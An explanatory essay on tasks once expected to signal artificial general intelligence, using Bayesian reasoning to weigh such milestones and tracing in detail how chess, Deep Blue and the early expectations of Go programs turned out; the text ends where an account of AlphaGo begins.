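# Milestones Once Expected to Signal Artificial General Intelligence, and How They Turned Out

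## What a list of AGI precursors claims

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers have named tasks that they expected a machine to master only on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Chess is the best known. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, says many people took the match as a symbolic test of whether computers were catching up with human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also says that some had long thought skill at chess a sign of general intelligence. But Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, and almost thirty years later people still argue about whether any machine has reached AGI.

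Similar lists have included Go, conversation, driving and mathematical proof. Nobody appears to have published a study showing that the lists have mostly been reliable, as is sometimes claimed. The claim is still being tested, and the result depends a good deal on what the person who wrote a list meant by including a task.

### Terms

A milestone is a specific task that somebody has proposed because they believe a machine's first success at it will be evidence about AGI. "Beat the world chess champion" is a milestone, but "Become more creative" isn't one until somebody says what would count. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat falsifiable statements of the form "if X happens, then so will Y" as predictions. An entry on a list of AGI precursors usually gives only the "if" half of such a statement, so the reader has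 to guess what is supposed to follow from success at the task.

Which tasks belong on a list of AGI precursors depends on the definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) looks for human-level results in ten equally weighted broad abilities and does not consider economic value. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers have often asked about a more demanding standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AGI would have to be able to fold laundry in a stranger's house under that last definition, but not under one that covers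 only cognitive tasks, such as the one in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). The wording also affects the expected dates. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Engineers build or train a special-purpose system, such as a chess engine, for one task or a small family of tasks. A general-purpose system does many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. The main current example is the large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions and reason. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* places the shift to general-purpose systems in the early 2020s and describes all earlier AI systems as narrow, meaning special-purpose.

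The boundary between narrow and general systems is not sharp. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts how Morris and colleagues sorted systems into "narrow" and "general" in 2023, and how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels, the highest covering all human cognitive tasks. The objection makes no difference for Deep Blue, which is at the bottom of any such scale. It matters more for a program that plays several board games, or one that handles any question in mathematics but nothing else.

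### Preconditions, warning signs and proofs

Someone who puts a task on a list of AGI precursors may be making any of three claims about it:

- A precondition is a milestone that any AGI must be able to reach, so that it comes no later than AGI.
- A warning sign is a milestone whose achievement makes it much more likely that AGI is near.
- A proof is a milestone that, according to its proposer, only an AGI could reach.

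A list of preconditions for AGI is almost bound to look reliable, because AGI itself will meet any that no earlier machine has met. Adding a column of figures is a precondition of AGI, and mechanical calculators met it centuries ago. Every item on a list like this could come true before AGI, and we would have learned nothing about when AGI will arrive. Nothing that happens before AGI can refute the list either. It fails only if a machine that people accept as an AGI lacks one of the listed abilities, and even then the author can reply that the machine is not an AGI.

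Such a list is still useful for the items that remain open, because AGI has not arrived while a true precondition is unmet. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading language model, takes this approach. It lists abilities that language models then seemed to lack and that AGI would need, including creative insight and robust reasoning, and warns that the list is incomplete and may be inaccurate.

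If a list claims that doing a certain task would prove a system is AGI, a single special-purpose program that does the task refutes the claim. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess could do more than play chess, and Deep Blue was the counterexample. Researchers who call a task "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building AGI itself, are making nearly the same claim about it.

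Warning signs are the most interesting precursors and the hardest to score. A 2020 article proposed three, which it called canaries after the birds miners used to detect bad air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises them as the automatic formulation of learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants said what evidence would considerably change their views on the automation of AI research. The most frequent answer concerned programming. One participant named 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and others pointed to the length of task that a system can finish unaided. These participants would then expect much more to follow soon, but they don't claim that only an AGI could write the 10,000 lines.

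*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) gives a causal reason to expect further progress after certain milestones. In its method, experts identify milestones on the way to some event and draw a graph of which ones depend on which. The milestones that underpin many others are the canaries. The paper's precedent is the training of many-layered neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects a network in small steps. This arguably laid the ground for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Cremer and Whittlestone describe the method as a prototype, and the graph is only as good as the experts' beliefs about what depends on what. But experts have to state why they expect one milestone to lead to others. An expert in 1960 who put chess at the root of such a graph would have had to draw arrows from chess to everything else,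 and others could have questioned each arrow.

Chess fares differently under each claim. It holds up as a precondition, because an AGI should be able to play it well. It failed as a proof in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without being an AGI. It also did badly as a warning sign, since little followed, although one bad warning does not discredit a list the way one counterexample refutes a proof.

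### How far a milestone should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. Write A for "AGI arrives within ten years" and M for "a machine has met the milestone". In its odds form the rule is:

P(A | M) / P(not A | M) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(M | A) / P(M | not A)]

The odds on A after the news equal the odds before it multiplied by the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the milestone's probability if AGI is near divided by its probability if it is not.

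Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability of AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the milestone has a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so seeing the milestone changes the odds to 1.125 to 9 and raises the probability of AGI to about 11%. If the 0.8 were instead 0.1, the ratio would be 9, the odds would become 9 to 9, and the probability would rise to 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from the probability of the milestone if AGI is not near. A milestone that would very probably occur if AGI were near is therefore nearly useless as a warning if it is almost as likely to occur otherwise.

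The same arithmetic covers the case in which the milestone has not been met, and the limiting case of a proof:

| Kind of milestone | P(M) if AGI is near | P(M) if it is not | Estimate if met | Estimate if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition that special-purpose programs also reach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 5% |
| Strong warning sign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 1% |
| Proof | 0.9 | 0 | 100% | 1% |

In the top row, failure tells us more than success: meeting the milestone adds one percentage point, and not meeting it roughly halves the estimate. (The 0.9 there is not 1, even for a strict precondition, because AGI could be eight years off and the milestone five.)

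Milestones also overlap, so a long run of successes on one kind of test may be no more evidence than a single success. Two strong warning signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise the estimate from 10% to 90% if they were independent given whether AGI is near. If a machine that meets the first is sure to meet the second, the second adds nothing and the estimate stays at 50%. *The AI Progress Paradox*, by the same writer as *Towards Better Milestones*, compares this to a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments, which is impressive but leads nobody to conclude that the player will win the Tour de France next.

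A milestone's value as evidence of AGI depends on P(M | not A), the probability that engineers will find a way to do the task without general intelligence. This is also the probability people have been least able to judge. *The AI Progress Paradox* attributes the early faith in chess to the fact that the only known chess players were people, who are general intelligences, so a method without general intelligence looked improbable until programmers built one. As a partial remedy, *Towards Better Milestones* suggests distrusting tasks in closed settings with tidy scoring, such as chess or a bar exam, because shortcuts tend to exist there, and preferring real work with money at stake. That seems a sensible rule of thumb, but it gives no way to estimate the probability for a particular task in advance.

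### Three questions for every item

Nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting cases. That would take many arrivals of AGI, and there has been at most one. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about the whole business of forecasting AGI, which has no resolved forecasts against which to check a forecaster's calibration. What the historical record can supply is less direct, and it comes from asking the same three questions of each item on each list:

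1. Did it happen?
2. Was the system that first did it special-purpose or general-purpose?
3. Did unlike abilities follow within a few years?

For chess the answers are yes, special-purpose, and no.

It can be hard to say whether a milestone happened, because a machine can meet its wording without showing the ability it was meant to test. *Towards Better Milestones* gives the example of a machine's first published book. A program called Racter met that milestone in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of prose and verse that attracted interest only because a computer had written it. Programs have also "passed" the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, since the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified. In such cases, a fair score has to record both whether the machine met the wording and whether it showed the intended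 ability.

The kind of system matters because it bears on P(M | not A). If a special-purpose system does the task, then the task can be done without general intelligence. *Towards Better Milestones* excludes scientific results from special-purpose programs, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they may be valuable without being progress towards AGI. Keeping them is better for judging old lists, since they are the cases in which a list's author may have been wrong.

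Asking which abilities followed a milestone is a substitute for asking whether AGI followed, and it can mislead. Language models followed within a few years of any milestone that a machine met in the late 2010s, whether or not the milestone had anything to do with them. A "yes" is therefore stronger evidence when the later abilities appeared in the same system, or in one that its builders developed from it by the same method.

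It also helps if someone other than the author scores a list. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own scoring of them was very inaccurate.

"Before AGI" is a provisional label, because people dispute whether AGI has already arrived. The dispute is hard to settle partly because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, when AGI means matching human performance on a set of tasks, whoever claims it has arrived also chooses the tasks. Anyone who dates AGI's arrival to a past year must also accept that nothing machines were still unable to do that year was a precondition for it.

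### Which lists people remember

The closest thing to a finding that expert lists were reliable concerns only when milestones would be reached. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to forecast 32 specific milestones, and 352 of them replied. Scott Alexander reviewed the answers six years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in Asterisk, and judged that overall the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". But a researcher can correctly predict when a machine will write a passable school essay and still be quite wrong about what else that machine will be able to do. Forecasts for AGI itself have fared worse. Armstrong and colleagues found that they varied widely and did not converge, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts.

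The older forecasts that people quote are also a poor sample of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to the original sources. About 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Some famous quotations are weaker than their reputation suggests. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

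Still, the optimism was real. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42%, a figure few people quote, thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away, while 27% expected them within twenty years.

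Successes are forgotten for a different reason, which Korf (1997) describes in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* IBM answered "no" to that question on its website. Korf thought this was typical of successful branches of AI, whose practitioners found their own conferences and journals and stop calling their work AI, leaving the parent field with its failures. Remembering the bold misses and forgetting the successes would both make the old lists look worse than they were. Someone looking back from the age of language models could just as easily make the opposite mistake, by picking out the forecasts that now seem shrewd. The only safeguard against either mistake is to score whole lists in their original wording.

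## Chess and the inference from human to machine ability

Decades before anyone built a strong chess program, several people wrote down what one would mean, so the outcome is easy to check against their original wording. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, hoped the methods would carry over to other problems. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon thought a successful program would capture what is central to human thought. Douglas Hofstadter thought the program would be generally intelligent.

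### What people expected of a chess machine

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how an ordinary computer could play a tolerably good game. He admitted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that its solution would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems" of greater significance. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines that could design electrical filters, route telephone calls, translate between languages, orchestrate a melody and carry out logical deductions. He believed all of them were possible in the immediate future.

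Shannon thought chess the ideal place to start. The rules and the goal are sharply defined, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. His remaining reason was that most people supposed skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow the concept of thinking. Neither choice implies that the machine would be good at anything else. Shannon also wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the chief weakness of such a machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes, a limitation one would not expect in a general intelligence.

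Newell, Shaw and Simon, who developed a chess program called NSS in the late 1950s, went further, writing in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described the thinking behind this claim in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes. They wrote that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles underlie all intelligent behaviour, and that these could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else and then applied to other work that needs intelligence. They were writing in retrospect and called this belief a "faith", so their account may make it seem tidier than it was.

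The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod called chess "the Drosophila of AI", after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. According to a defence of the comparison reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, early work on flies laid down the theoretical framework of genetics, which much later led to genetic engineering, and chess would do the same for the engineering of knowledge and thought. Many of the field's founders worked on computer chess. Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), in *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, named Alan Turing, Shannon, Newell, Simon, John McCarthy and Ken Thompson among those who had put significant effort into it.

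Hofstadter's claim comes from a list of ten "Questions and Speculations" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on minds, logic and self-reference. He asked whether there would be chess programs that can beat anyone, and answered no. He thought there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but that they would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. One of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system" and survey it from outside, and that nobody can confine a program to chess once it has this ability. He presented all ten answers as personal opinions that might change.

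A single narrow program that beat everyone would be enough to refute Hofstadter's claim. Shannon's hope is harder to test because it concerns what other people would later do with the methods.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon calculated why no computer will. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. He reckoned that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (That is an understatement. The arithmetic gives about 10¹⁰⁶.)

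A chess program therefore looks only some way ahead. It builds a game tree, a branching record of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. At the tips of the tree it stops and scores each position with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who stands better. In Shannon's simple example, each side gets points for what it has, and the program subtracts Black's total from White's:

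| What a side has | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weakness in the pawns (a doubled, backward or isolated pawn) | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

Suppose White has one more rook, Black has one more bishop, and White has one more doubled pawn and ten more legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so White is ahead by about two and a half pawns. The king's weight of 200 exceeds all the other terms combined, so the program treats checkmate as decisive.

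Shannon offered the formula only as an illustration, and it works only in quiet positions. If White has just captured Black's queen in an exchange, the formula would show White a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture.

The program then works back from the tips of the tree by a rule called minimax. It takes the highest available score at White's turns and the lowest at Black's, on the assumption that each side will play its best move. Shannon drew a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best replies, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the move worth +1. The table shows the same three results, with invented scores for the other six positions.

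| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, 0 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, −2 | −6 |

Plain minimax scores all nine positions, but alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision, A, after scoring only six. The program first scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White at least +1. Black's first reply to B leads to −7, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program skips them. The first reply to C gives +5, which doesn't rule C out, but the second gives −6, so the program skips the third.

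The saving is small here but very large in a deep tree. With b legal moves in every position and a search d half-moves deep (a half-move is one move by one side), plain minimax scores bᵈ positions. If the program always tries the best move first, and d is even, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1. For 30 moves and a depth of eight, this reduces the count from about 656 billion positions to 1.6 million. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon invented the method, and McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno each invented it independently.

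Deep Blue searched in this general way, at a speed nobody had reached before. IBM's engineers built it around hundreds of chips they had designed solely for chess. A few weeks after the second match against Kasparov, Lake (1997) reported that the hardware could analyse 200 million positions a second, and that the team had also improved the evaluation function and added chess knowledge. Some of that knowledge came from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and the machine also had a guide to opening moves. At three minutes a move, the average given in the Washington Examiner, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions before each move. If every position had 30 legal moves, this would cover about seven half-moves without pruning and about fourteen with perfect pruning. A real program reaches a depth between the two, and follows some lines further than others.

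Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in their second match. In the first, in February 1996, it won the opening game but lost the match 4–2, as Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* records. After losing that game, Kasparov studied the program's play and found weaknesses in it. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an article from the University of Alberta's computing department, the consensus afterwards was that his dominance would have grown if the match had continued. In the rematch in May 1997, each side won one of the first five games and the other three were drawn. Deep Blue won the match by winning the sixth game.

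### The step from player to program

Set out in full, the reasoning that made chess look like a sign of general intelligence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who play chess very well do it by planning, remembering, judging positions and learning.
2. A machine that plays as well must have these abilities too.
3. These abilities are useful for many other tasks.
4. So a machine that plays chess very well will be able to do many other tasks.

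Psychological research supported the first premise. Newell wrote in 1973 that studies of human players had already shown that chess involves reasoning, search, and complex processes of perception and memory. He added that, more generally, it involves planning, evaluation, redefinition of the situation, and several kinds of learning, from noticing something during a game to studying books. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) quotes this passage and accepts it as a description of people, but argues that it was a mistake to assume a machine would need the same abilities. A person who has these abilities can learn chess and much else, but a programmer whose only goal is to win at chess can take "radical shortcuts" and build a program that lacks them.

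Deep Blue needed a substitute for each ability a human player uses, but these shortcuts were specific to chess or supplied by its builders. In place of a player's judgement, it evaluated positions with a formula that people had written and adjusted. It compared huge numbers of possible move sequences instead of forming a plan. IBM's engineers changed the program between matches, whereas a human player learns from a lost game.

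Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, showed that Deep Blue's knowledge was narrow even within chess. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, he pointed out that the program could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one (it won't, since bishops move diagonally) or answer the question "What is checkmate?" A child who has known the rules for a week can answer both questions. Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

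A small version of this case had existed since 1914. Shannon describes a machine by the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo that played the ending of king and rook against king, and forced checkmate in a few moves however its human opponent played. A person has to learn that ending and needs some foresight to play it, but the machine needed only an explicit set of rules. In 1950 nobody knew whether comparable rules existed for the whole game.

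Kasparov did not play perfectly, so a machine could beat him by looking further ahead than he did, often enough. Shannon's figure of 10¹²⁰ lines was for perfect play. Searching that many lines is hopeless, so the figure may have made a shortcut look less likely than it was, by suggesting that a program would need a cleverer method, perhaps the human one. Simon had expected a program to win by selectivity, his term for knowing where to look, and had helped to design one that imitated how grandmasters think. In 1996 he told the New York Times that he had not understood that brute force would bring computers level with people. His 1957 forecast of a computer champion within ten years came true thirty years late, and by a different method from the one he had in mind.

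Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, treats inferring a machine's method from its success as a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. Even if any machine with general intelligence can play chess, a machine that can play chess need not have general intelligence. This is correct, but a win at chess could still have been good evidence of general intelligence, though not proof, if programmers had not found a way to play well without it.

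Roitblat better explains why machines could play chess well in another way. He calls chess a well-structured problem because it has a definite test for success, a complete description of every state, and a fixed set of moves between states. Both players see everything, and chance plays no part. Programmers could therefore reduce playing chess to searching a tree, which they already had methods for. Shannon recommended the game for nearly the same reasons. He wanted a problem with sharp rules and a clear goal, in a form that suited digital computers. Such a problem is also a good candidate for a solution by a special-purpose machine, which made chess a weaker test of general intelligence.

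People who knew chess far better than the programmers also wrongly accepted the second premise. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described how Deep Blue, in their first game in 1996, moved a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. He called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and said it was his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

In the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov met another move that he thought only a human would make, an illogical sacrifice, and he suspected that someone at IBM had interfered. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, explained long afterwards that the program had failed to settle on a best move and a safeguard had made it play one at random. On this account, worry about the move helped to cause the blunder that lost Kasparov the last game. His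 understanding of why a person would play such a move did not help him work out why the machine had played it.

Edgar Allan Poe had made the opposite mistake more than a century earlier. Shannon retells the story of the Maelzel Chess Automaton, which toured as a chess-playing machine. Poe argued that it must have a person inside because it sometimes lost. There was indeed a chess master inside, but Poe was wrong to assume that a machine that could win at all would always win.

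The third premise, that the abilities would be useful elsewhere, is true of people's planning and memory but not of what Deep Blue had instead. Chollet writes that neither the program nor the knowledge its builders had gained could generalise beyond similar board games. That also bears on Shannon's more modest hope for the methods. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, recall the old argument that serious progress on so complex a game would produce insights and techniques for real-world problems, and dismiss it with "well, no".

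Shannon deserves some credit, since machines have done most of the things on his list and tree search is a standard technique in computing. But today's translation programs, for example, are neural networks and did not develop from chess programs. Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future* calls Deep Blue the high-water mark of an older kind of AI that relied on rules engineers wrote by hand and that neural networks soon eclipsed. Computers did not go on to beat humans at everything soon after the match, although many people had thought they would.

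The claim by Newell, Shaw and Simon has a slightly better defence. Their own wording refers to a successful chess machine, and Deep Blue was successful without penetrating to the core of anything human. But Feigenbaum and McCorduck's version refers to penetrating "to the essence of great chess playing". If this means finding out how great players play, Deep Blue's builders never did so, and its victory doesn't show whether the principles behind those players' chess apply elsewhere.

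### Whether chess shows intelligence in people

Chollet accepts the weaker claim that chess skill is a sign of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, he argues, so anyone who plays at a high level must have learned it using a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other skills. A program's skill may instead come from the learning ability of the people who built it. Deep Blue's play showed the intelligence of its engineers, who could have moved on to other problems after the match.

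Feigenbaum and McCorduck seem to disagree, remarking that somebody should perhaps have paid attention to all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional, and to all the brilliant people who play mediocre chess. Taken at face value, this means that chess skill is a poor guide to how clever people are.

Both can be right, because they address different questions. Chollet's argument requires only that strong players have the general learning ability that nearly all people share. Weak players have it too, and may have spent their time on something else. Feigenbaum and McCorduck compare people who all have this ability and ask whether better chess players have more of it. Even a perfect correlation between chess ratings and intelligence test scores would answer only the second question.

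In either case, the correlation would not help in assessing machines. In people, the same general ability underlies chess and other skills, so success at one may be evidence of ability in the others. A correlation measured among people depends on that general ability, so it is not evidence about a machine that plays chess without it. The same caution applies to any exam written for humans, such as a bar exam, because its examiners can assume that every candidate is a person.

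### Hofstadter's reversal

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996, after Kasparov came from behind to win their match, a New York Times reporter asked several scientists and philosophers what the machine's single win meant. In the version published by The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Hofstadter called the win "a watershed event" but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that it was possible to play chess without deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Writers sometimes present these remarks as a response to Kasparov's 1997 defeat, which came fifteen months later.

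Hofstadter narrowed the concept of thinking so that skilful chess no longer required it, which was one of the two responses Shannon had foreseen in 1950. Simon, in the same article, chose the other and said he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking". He pointed out that the program had a sophisticated evaluation system and could discard useless moves without following them up. He thought this mixture of brute force and selectivity differed from human thought only in its proportions.

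Others divided in the same way. Monroe Newborn, who had written one of the early chess programs, also argued that programs like Deep Blue think. He spoke at a Stanford University symposium on the subject in October 1997. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compared the machine to a calculator. A person needs a mind to do arithmetic, but when a calculator does it, we conclude only that "arithmetic can be done without a mind".

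Whether Simon or Hofstadter was right about the word "thinking" makes no difference to any conclusion about AGI. They could agree on every fact about how Deep Blue worked, and that it could only play chess. Someone who calls its search "thinking" has to accept that thinking, in this sense, need not be general.

Davis thought that Hofstadter had been literally wrong but "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. The book is about the power to step outside a game and view it from a higher level, which was how Kasparov had found and exploited the machine's weaknesses in 1996. Davis foresaw that a later program might win anyway, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. The 1997 result is consistent with that, but it contradicts Hofstadter's prediction. Stepping outside the game helps a human player win, but a machine can win without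 this ability, so a win is no evidence that the machine has it.

In a 2007 interview, Hofstadter said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would beat the world champion. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said Deep Blue's victory revealed nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. More recently, he has given the match more importance. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes him listing Kasparov's defeat as an early case in a series of "unreachable goals" that started toppling, followed by Go, translation and answers to difficult questions in ordinary language. The list describes his own surprise accurately enough, but it is weak evidence about chess because the later goals were reached by methods other than Deep Blue's.

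### The dissenters

Not everyone expected so much of chess. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus the most substantive of the early critics of AI. He guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, but says he can't be confident of it.

John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, told the New York Times in 1996 that chess is mathematically trivial. He said that each position has an optimal move because both players have perfect information, and that a machine that finds better moves than we do is no more important than a pocket calculator. But Shannon had shown both that a best move exists in every position and that no machine could hope to find it by complete search, so the existence of a best move does not by itself make chess easy. Chess is still a cleaner problem for a tree-searching program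 than war or football, the examples Searle contrasted it with.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was also unimpressed. MIT News (1997) reported that he saw the victory as a limited step in a slow, steady progression from Turing's first chess program. He said he would not be surprised if, in a hundred years, the right software enabled an IBM 360, a computer from the 1960s, to beat any human opponent. If so, Deep Blue needed most of its speed only because nobody had yet found a more efficient way to play.

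McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, made a similar complaint more sharply. He liked Kronrod's comparison of chess to the fruit fly, and noted that playing chess "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others". But he thought researchers had stopped using the game to study those mechanisms and turned it into a sport. He compared this to what might have happened if geneticists had organised fruit fly races after 1910 and concentrated on breeding flies to win them.

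One of the mechanisms McCarthy had in mind was partition. A human player often divides a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyses them more or less separately, and then considers how they interact. Chess programs examined the position only as a whole, and computing power made up for the inefficiency. McCarthy proposed imagining a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought that people would play on it almost as well as on a normal board, because they divide up problems of every kind, and that a program built on the existing principles would have too many moves to consider to search deeply.

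If McCarthy was right, a win at ordinary chess was a poor test, and a small change to the rules would have made a better one. His complaint also leaves open a version of the original hope, that a program built to play chess as people do might have taught researchers about more than chess. Deep Blue is not evidence against this, because its builders were trying to win rather than to imitate human play. McCarthy thought that programs were weak at Go because they could not play it well without partitioning the position.

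## Go and other games, and what carried over from them

After Deep Blue's win, people shifted their expectations from chess to Go, an East Asian board game that programs still played badly. Plaat (2026) says in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, that Go became the "new grand test of intelligence".

### What people expected of a Go program

George Johnson stated the expectation most clearly in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, a New York Times article from July 1997. He wrote that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would show artificial intelligence "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The people he interviewed made different claims. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a fan of the game, said it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. He added that a reasonably intelligent person could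 learn to beat every existing program in a few months. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest programs, The Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search worthless for the game and said, "You have to make a program play smart like a person."

Johnson was describing a warning sign, since a machine only "beginning" to match human intelligence may still be far from AGI. Fotland's remark repeats the second premise of the old argument about chess, that a machine must play the way people do in order to play well. He had better grounds for it than the chess enthusiasts, because the shortcut that had worked for chess was plainly failing at Go.

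Programmers also hoped, as Shannon had, that the methods would be useful elsewhere. Martin Mueller, the author of another Go program, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Chips Stacked to Master Japanese Chess* that playing a game well meant solving "the same kinds of questions" that come up in real-life problems. The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) reprints Fotland's prediction, made that year, that a strong Go program would teach researchers more than a strong chess program about making computers think like people.

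### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

Deep Blue searched a tree of possible moves and scored the positions at the ends of its branches. According to Johnson, a chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn, and a Go player about 200. Looking ahead 14 moves, seven by each side, therefore gives about 4 × 10²¹ lines of play in chess and 1.6 × 10³² in Go. Pruning can reduce each number to roughly its square root. At Deep Blue's speed, the pruned chess search would take about five minutes and the pruned Go search a year and a half.

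Even a computer fast enough for that search would have gained little, because nobody knew how to score the positions. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the value of the pieces. In Go all stones are identical, there is no king, and one stone can turn a large enclosure into a captured group. Strong players judge at a glance whether a group of stones is "alive", meaning safe from capture, or "dead", but programmers could not write that judgement down as a formula.

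Fotland's program shows that the number of moves was only part of what made Go difficult. It recognised about 1,100 patterns and used about 200 strategic ideas to narrow its choice to five or ten moves a turn, fewer than a chess player has. It was still weak, because it had to pick the right moves to consider and then judge the positions they led to.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which got around the lack of a good formula for evaluating Go positions. The program plays many fast, random games to the end from a position and records which moves win most often. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech account of the later AlphaGo match, this brought programs up to the level of experienced amateurs. They could beat leading professionals only with a four-stone head start. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a win without a head start was perhaps ten years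 away, but it took about a year and a half.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

The winning program was AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains how the program combined two kinds of neural network with tree search.

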